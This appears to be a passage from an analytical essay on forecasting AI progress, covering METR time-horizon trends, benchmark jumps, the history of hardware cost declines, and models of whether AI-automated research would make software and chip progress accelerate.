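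Some evidence suggests that AI progress can continue without larger training runs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely from other improvements, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from which answers succeed. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, credits much of the recent advance to tools such as code interpreters. Similarly, chip designers turned to multiple cores when clock speeds stalled. But reinforcement learning and tool use also need computing, so progress could depend less on large training runs without depending less on computing.

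The rate may have changed again since October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since then as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the reason and attributed most of the change to AI's help with research. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

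Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report. The public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. METR also warned that its comparison period might have been unusually slow.

### Benchmarks and real work

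METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program checks the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that few real jobs are like this, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Both criticisms apply more to the length of the horizon than to its growth. If AI's horizon on messy work were always a tenth of its horizon on tidy tasks, both would still double at the same rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software and reported similar exponential trends there, though the horizons differed in length.

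Naam makes a more serious objection, that the gap between benchmark extrapolations and real work is widening. He uses records from inside AI companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and horizons doubled every 131 days, real-world horizons would lag the extrapolations by about 22 months. But he finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, and he had to adjust OpenAI's figures for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Still, these records are closer to what forecasters want to know than any benchmark.

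The gap could plausibly widen because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and METR's original tasks all have that property. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a broader set that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when AI systems designed new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful.

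### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Progress on a single test is often very uneven. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive reasoning puzzles, all of which people can solve. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi reprinted that month.

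A steady trend can produce a jump like this if a test's tasks are all about equally hard. If each task takes 100 steps, an AI that gets 5% of steps wrong completes 0.6% of the tasks, and one that gets 0.36% wrong completes 70%. To improve that much, the error rate has to halve 3.8 times, which would take about 16 months if it halved every 131 days. The models took eight months, so their progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster than METR's trend would suggest, though the puzzles may not behave like chains of independent steps.

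METR's measure is smoother because its tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, so at any time AI models are just becoming able to do some of them. Similarly, a computer can improve steadily while its components improve in jumps at different times.

The average is easier to extrapolate, but it doesn't show when AI will gain a particular ability, which is often what people want to know. In an older example from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, someone in 2013 might have forecast speech recognition scores for 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Likewise, a good forecast of METR's horizon wouldn't have given the date when AI learned to solve ARC-AGI-3.

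### How far hardware history applies

Eighty years of cheaper computing are direct evidence only about the hardware part of AI's growth, which is about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The history of chip factories is more relevant to the rest, and it is discouraging. The cost of a factory doubled about every four years and sales nearly kept up, while the cost of a training run has been doubling every 6.6 months. Total spending on AI chips has grown more slowly, by roughly 68% a year if computing sold rises 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar 1.49-fold. Even at that rate, spending of $1 trillion a year would reach $100 trillion within nine years, which is close to today's world economic output.

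Computing hardware kept improving after the technology behind it changed, so the trend in AI time horizons could also outlast the methods behind it. METR's series starts in 2019, and AI has been through one such change since then, as reinforcement learning began to supply some of the gains that had come from larger training runs. That one change is much weaker evidence than hardware's moves from relays to tubes, transistors and chips. A trend can also continue but slow down a lot, as the hardware trend did after 1975.

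The difference changes the forecast dates. AI's time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, and it would have to double 7.4 times to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. If each doubling takes 131 days, AI would reach that horizon in late 2028. If the doubling time lengthened in the same proportion as computing's did after 1975, it would take until mid-2030. If budgets stopped growing and algorithms slowed along with computing, it would take until late 2036.

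## What happens to the trend if AI does the research

If AI systems take over the research, the possible causes of the doubling lead to very different forecasts. If computing improves with calendar time, the pace should not change, but if it improves with research effort, each doubling might come sooner than the last.

### Calendar time and thinking time

Human brains have not become faster since 1945, so each calendar year has given each researcher one year of thinking. Progress in computing may have followed calendar time or the time researchers spent thinking. Past data fit both descriptions equally well, and their predictions would differ only if researchers started to think faster.

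Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Kurzweil about a chart with a single trend line predicting when a $1,000 computer would match one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked why the trend would keep its old pace once minds with that much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that such minds were what would keep it going, and seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips would rise as fast as the minds' ability to improve them.

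Kurzweil gave this answer on the spot, and Yudkowsky notes that he may have changed his view since. Yudkowsky also offers a better argument for Kurzweil's side: the trend has lasted through several kinds of hardware, while nobody has any experience with superintelligent engineers. But for the old pace to continue, chip research would suddenly have to become much harder just as AI took over, and there is no known reason why it should.

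### Researchers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky works out an extreme case. The researchers are simulated human minds, and they run on the chips they design. Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the researchers' thinking time and *s* the speed of computers. Suppose that speed grows exponentially with thinking time:

*s* = *e*<sup>*y*</sup>

For human researchers, *y* equals *t*, which gives the familiar exponential trend. Simulated researchers think at the speed of their computers, so

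*dy*/*dt* = *e*<sup>*y*</sup>

Moving *y* to one side and integrating gives *e*<sup>−*y*</sup> = *C* − *t*, where *C* is a constant, and therefore

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

The speed of computers is then 1/(*C* − *t*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*.

The same thing is easier to see in doubling times. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of thinking in 9 months, and the 18 months after that in 4.5. Infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total. This calculation keeps the researchers' speed fixed during each doubling. If they moved to faster chips continuously, as the equation assumes, they would reach infinite speed after 18 / 0.693 = 26 months.

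To test how strong the feedback is, Yudkowsky imagines giving these researchers chips from six doublings ahead. They would immediately work 64 times as fast, whereas he had guessed that chips from ten years ahead would hardly help Intel's human engineers. Obstacles would also cause shorter delays, because at 64 times human speed, one that held up chip technology for ten years of thinking time would last about eight calendar weeks.

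He did not mean this as a forecast. Real computers can't become infinitely fast, and he calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". Factories, robots, sensors and customers would have to speed up along with the researchers. The scenario also makes minds faster but not smarter, which he thinks leaves out the interesting part, and it doesn't include running more researchers as computing gets cheaper. His later paper makes only a qualitative claim, that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use their results to speed up their own thinking.

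### Hanson's and Tyler's objections

In the discussion below the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that a loop in which each factor helps the next to grow need not produce accelerating growth. He called the model "extremely stark" because it leaves out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. Those models normally include equipment as well as labour, and diminishing returns to adding more of one without the other.

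Suppose instead that only nine of the 18 months go to thinking, and the other nine go to building and testing, which faster minds cannot shorten. The doublings then take 18 months, 13.5, 11.3 and so on, toward a limit of nine. Progress ends up exponential again, at twice the original rate.

Yudkowsky had avoided this problem by assuming that the factories would speed up too. He agreed with Hanson that most self-improving systems would not take off, because one stagnant part can hold back the rest. Hanson also expects fast growth. Yudkowsky describes Hanson's model of an economy with simulated workers, in which world output doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. They disagree mainly about whether growth would keep accelerating.

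Tim Tyler argued that computers have helped people design better computers for decades, so the historical trend already includes that help. On this view, AI continues the same process, and there is no reason for the trend to speed up.

Tyler is right about the past, because the *β* of about 0.2 for chips already includes the benefit of better tools, and a forecaster who adds that benefit again counts it twice. But those tools always needed people to use them, and the supply of people grew slowly. An AI system that replaces those people removes that limit. The historical trend is therefore a poor guide to AI that does the whole job, though it is a fair guide to AI used as another design tool.

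### The condition for acceleration

Bloom and colleagues' equation can represent this change. It makes the growth rate of a technology *A* equal to *αS*/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>, where *S* is research effort. Suppose that effort now depends on the technology itself, so that *S* = *kA*<sup>*σ*</sup>, with *k* a constant. Then

growth rate of *A* = *αkA*<sup>*σ* − *β*</sup>

Growth accelerates if *σ* is greater than *β*, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if *σ* is smaller. Each doubling takes 2<sup>*β* − *σ*</sup> times as long as the one before.

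If a company spends a fixed sum on AI researchers, it can run twice as many when computing per dollar doubles, so *σ* is 1. With a *β* of 0.2, each doubling then takes 57% as long as the last. Yudkowsky's example corresponds to a *σ* of 1 and a *β* of 0, so his successive doublings take 18, 9 and 4.5 months.

Yudkowsky also argued that if difficulty rose regularly and steeply enough to prevent this acceleration, human engineers could not have improved chips exponentially, which they did. His argument would hold if the number of engineers had stayed constant, but it grew. If *β* were 2, research effort that rose by 70% a year would still have produced 35% annual growth in transistor counts. With AI researchers whose *σ* was 1, each doubling would then take twice as long as the last. Progress could therefore slow down even though past growth was exponential. The case for acceleration in chips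 depends on the low measured value of *β* and on AI being able to replace everything that research spending used to buy.

A 2018 blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives a reason to doubt that more intelligence would bring such large returns. Chess programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing better machines is similar, the growth rate of intelligence depends on the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after time *T* is then roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which grows barely faster than linearly.

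This is possible for intelligence, though progress in chess ratings forms a straight line partly because of the scale, on which each equal step multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. The comparison with chess is weak for hardware, because chips have improved faster than research effort has grown.

### What each driver predicts

The table compares three changes that could plausibly happen within the next few decades.

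| Driver | AI does the research | Spending stalls | A physical limit nears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | The doubling time stays the same | The doubling time stays the same | Progress continues on schedule if a new technology arrives, and otherwise stops |
| Industry targets | Firms meet the same dates with fewer people, unless competition brings the dates forward | Firms keep to the dates until they can't afford the factories | Firms miss the dates or redefine the targets |
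| Production | Costs fall faster only if factories also make more chips | Costs fall more slowly, as each year adds a smaller percentage to the total ever made | Each doubling of production cuts costs by less |
| Search attempts | Progress speeds up if AI can test designs in simulation, and much less if each test needs a factory | Attempts per year stop growing, so each halving of cost takes longer | A smaller share of attempts succeeds |
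| Research effort | Progress speeds up, and keeps accelerating if *σ* exceeds *β* | Progress slows gradually as rising difficulty outpaces effort | *β* rises, so the same effort achieves less |

Several drivers probably contribute to the trend, so AI would speed up only some of the progress. Suppose the roughly equal wartime split between production and outside progress applied to transistors, whose cost fell at a logarithmic rate of about 50% a year. If AI doubled the contribution from outside progress and production grew as before, the rate would rise to 75% a year, and the halving time would drop from 1.4 years to about 11 months. That would be a large change, but far from an explosion. The eventual effect could be larger, because cheaper chips would also raise sales and therefore production.

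A forecaster also has to decide whether AI will raise chip companies' research spending or replace it. The companies might use AI to cut their research budgets while keeping the same pace, as the account based on targets suggests. This is more plausible now than in the 1980s because only three companies make the most advanced logic chips.

### Forethought's estimates for software

AI might speed up its own progress fastest through software, because new chips need factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects such systems to do the work of millions of top researchers soon after they arrive, because the computing power used to train a model can then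 run a huge number of copies of it.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency or usefulness when cumulative research doubles. In the effort equation with a *σ* of 1, *r* is 1/*β*, and growth accelerates if *r* is above 1.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings instead take three and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

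The next table gives estimates of *r*, most of them from Epoch AI. The last column, 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, shows how long each doubling would take compared with the one before if AI did all the research.

| Field | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
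| Learning Atari games and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 | 77% |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | 61% |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 59% |
| GPUs, 2006 to 2022 | about 5 | 57% |
| Computing hardware in general | about 7 | 55% |

The hardware figures agree well with Bloom and colleagues' *β* of 0.2, which implies an *r* of 5. The software figures are much less certain. Estimates for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the fields Epoch AI studied, range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for algorithms in general compares a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the number of US programmers and computer science graduates, which is a very rough measure of effort.

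Efficiency measures also leave out new abilities and gains from how people use a model after training. Forethought thinks each of these could double *r*, and its best guess is about 1 to 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing every year. That range includes values well below and well above 1, so it doesn't settle whether software progress would accelerate. The central *β* of about 0.93 for AI algorithms corresponds to an *r* of about 1.1. Each doubling would then take 95% as long as the last, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary exponential over a few doublings.

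Progress could be very fast even without acceleration. Forethought guesses that so many AI researchers would cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, and software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* were 3, the doublings would take 30 days, 19, 12 and so on, and their number would reach infinity within three months if there were no limit. A fixed stock of chips must impose some limit, but nobody knows how far it is above the first systems able to automate AI research.

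### Experiments need computing

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing. Suppose that effort combines thinking *L* with computing for experiments *K*, in the form economists commonly use:

*S* = *L*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

If better software multiplies thinking but computing stays fixed, *σ* equals *a* instead of 1, and progress accelerates only if *a* × *r* is above 1. With the image recognition estimate of 1.4 for *r*, *a* would have to be above 0.71. If half the weight falls on experiments, so that *a* is 0.5, *r* has to be above 2.

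Forethought replies that experiments need less computing as algorithms improve, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the result is clear. And small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing.

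The argument that experiments will need less computing works best for questions that a model of a fixed ability can answer. Testing an idea in the largest model researchers can train still takes a large share of their chips, however efficient the algorithms have become. Some past advances may also have been easy to find because each increase in computing let researchers work at a scale nobody had explored. Forethought concedes that new ideas might run out faster than the historical data suggest if hardware stays fixed.

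Training time is another obstacle, because the largest runs take months. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut runs to a third of their length and still use ten times as much effective computing in each. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay acceleration but not prevent it. That seems right as long as efficiency keeps improving, but a company racing its competitors might prefer to use all of the gains to build a better model.

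O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster engineering mainly changes what researchers wait for. A team that writes its code in hours instead of days still has to wait for cluster time, electricity and clean data.

For chips, the physical steps are slower. A factory has to try a change to a transistor before anyone knows whether it works in mass production, and that can take years, as it did with Intel's fin-shaped transistors. AI could shorten the design work and replace more tests with simulations, but it would still have to wait for equipment to arrive and for wafers to pass through hundreds of steps. A better chip also speeds up AI researchers only once enough copies are running in data centres. Feedback through hardware would therefore start later than feedback through software, even if *β* is much lower for hardware.

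Hardware progress could still accelerate despite these delays. Robots might build factories faster, and a company with a very good design could have it made in existing factories. But even if AI cut the time needed to design, test and install a new generation of chips to a year, software that doubled every month would double a dozen times in that year.

### AI research inside OpenAI

AI systems already do a lot of the work at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over rather than from better models.

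Success depends heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis, 43% for building research infrastructure and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. If a project needs all of these, the kind of work agents do worst can limit its pace. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), predicts that as agents take over more tasks, those hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time, and computing may become a tighter limit.

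The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) states that OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. If an agent's day were as productive as a person's, total research effort would have risen more than fourfold. But the same report puts model improvement since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the period since late 2024. The periods overlap, and much of the agents' recent work has yet to appear in a finished model, so the real effect could be larger. METR's estimate for Anthropic is larger, at a 1.9-fold speedup.

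Another rough estimate comes from a survey that asked 101 OpenAI staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing. In the formula for *S*, these answers imply that *a* is about 0.41 and that the agents raise effective research effort by about 23%. Progress would then accelerate on fixed computing only if *r* were above 2.4, which is higher than the top of Forethought's reduced range. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and the formula may be wrong, but they suggest that computing matters at least as much as people.

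OpenAI's safety restrictions in August are further evidence of this. The company limited where its most advanced model could run, and the computing researchers used for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. In the same week, they increased their use of other models enough to offset about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI. Researchers evidently had more experiments to run than they had computing for.

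Most of the main ideas still come from people. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with every main idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers on the first stage of training had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but for now its researchers still decide what to work on.

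Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had leading agents do AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls these findings tentative, and the tests covered few projects. In the effort equation, an AI that can run experiments but not choose them makes each human researcher more productive, but the number of humans still limits total research effort.

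None of this evidence is about chip research. The agents' weakest results are for software that has to run efficiently on real machines, which is probably closer to chip design than monitoring a training run is. But engineers can check a chip's logic in simulation before making the chip, and AI does best on tasks whose results can be checked like this.

### Faster research and slow institutions

Even very fast research might change the world slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI affects the world. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety rules and the time needed to see how patients respond. An earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between advances in AI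 methods, the applications built with them, and the adoption of those applications, and predicts that the largest economic effects will take decades.

This argument is about AI's effects, so it is compatible with a doubling time of weeks for software inside an AI company. Kapoor and colleagues also treat the delays as problems to work on. They would ask, for instance, whether simulations could replace part of a drug trial.

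Slow adoption could still hold back computing itself, because revenue from one generation of chips pays for the factories that make the next. If AI made chip research much faster while hospitals, banks and governments took years to find uses for the extra computing, manufacturers could have designs for several new generations but only enough revenue to build factories for one.
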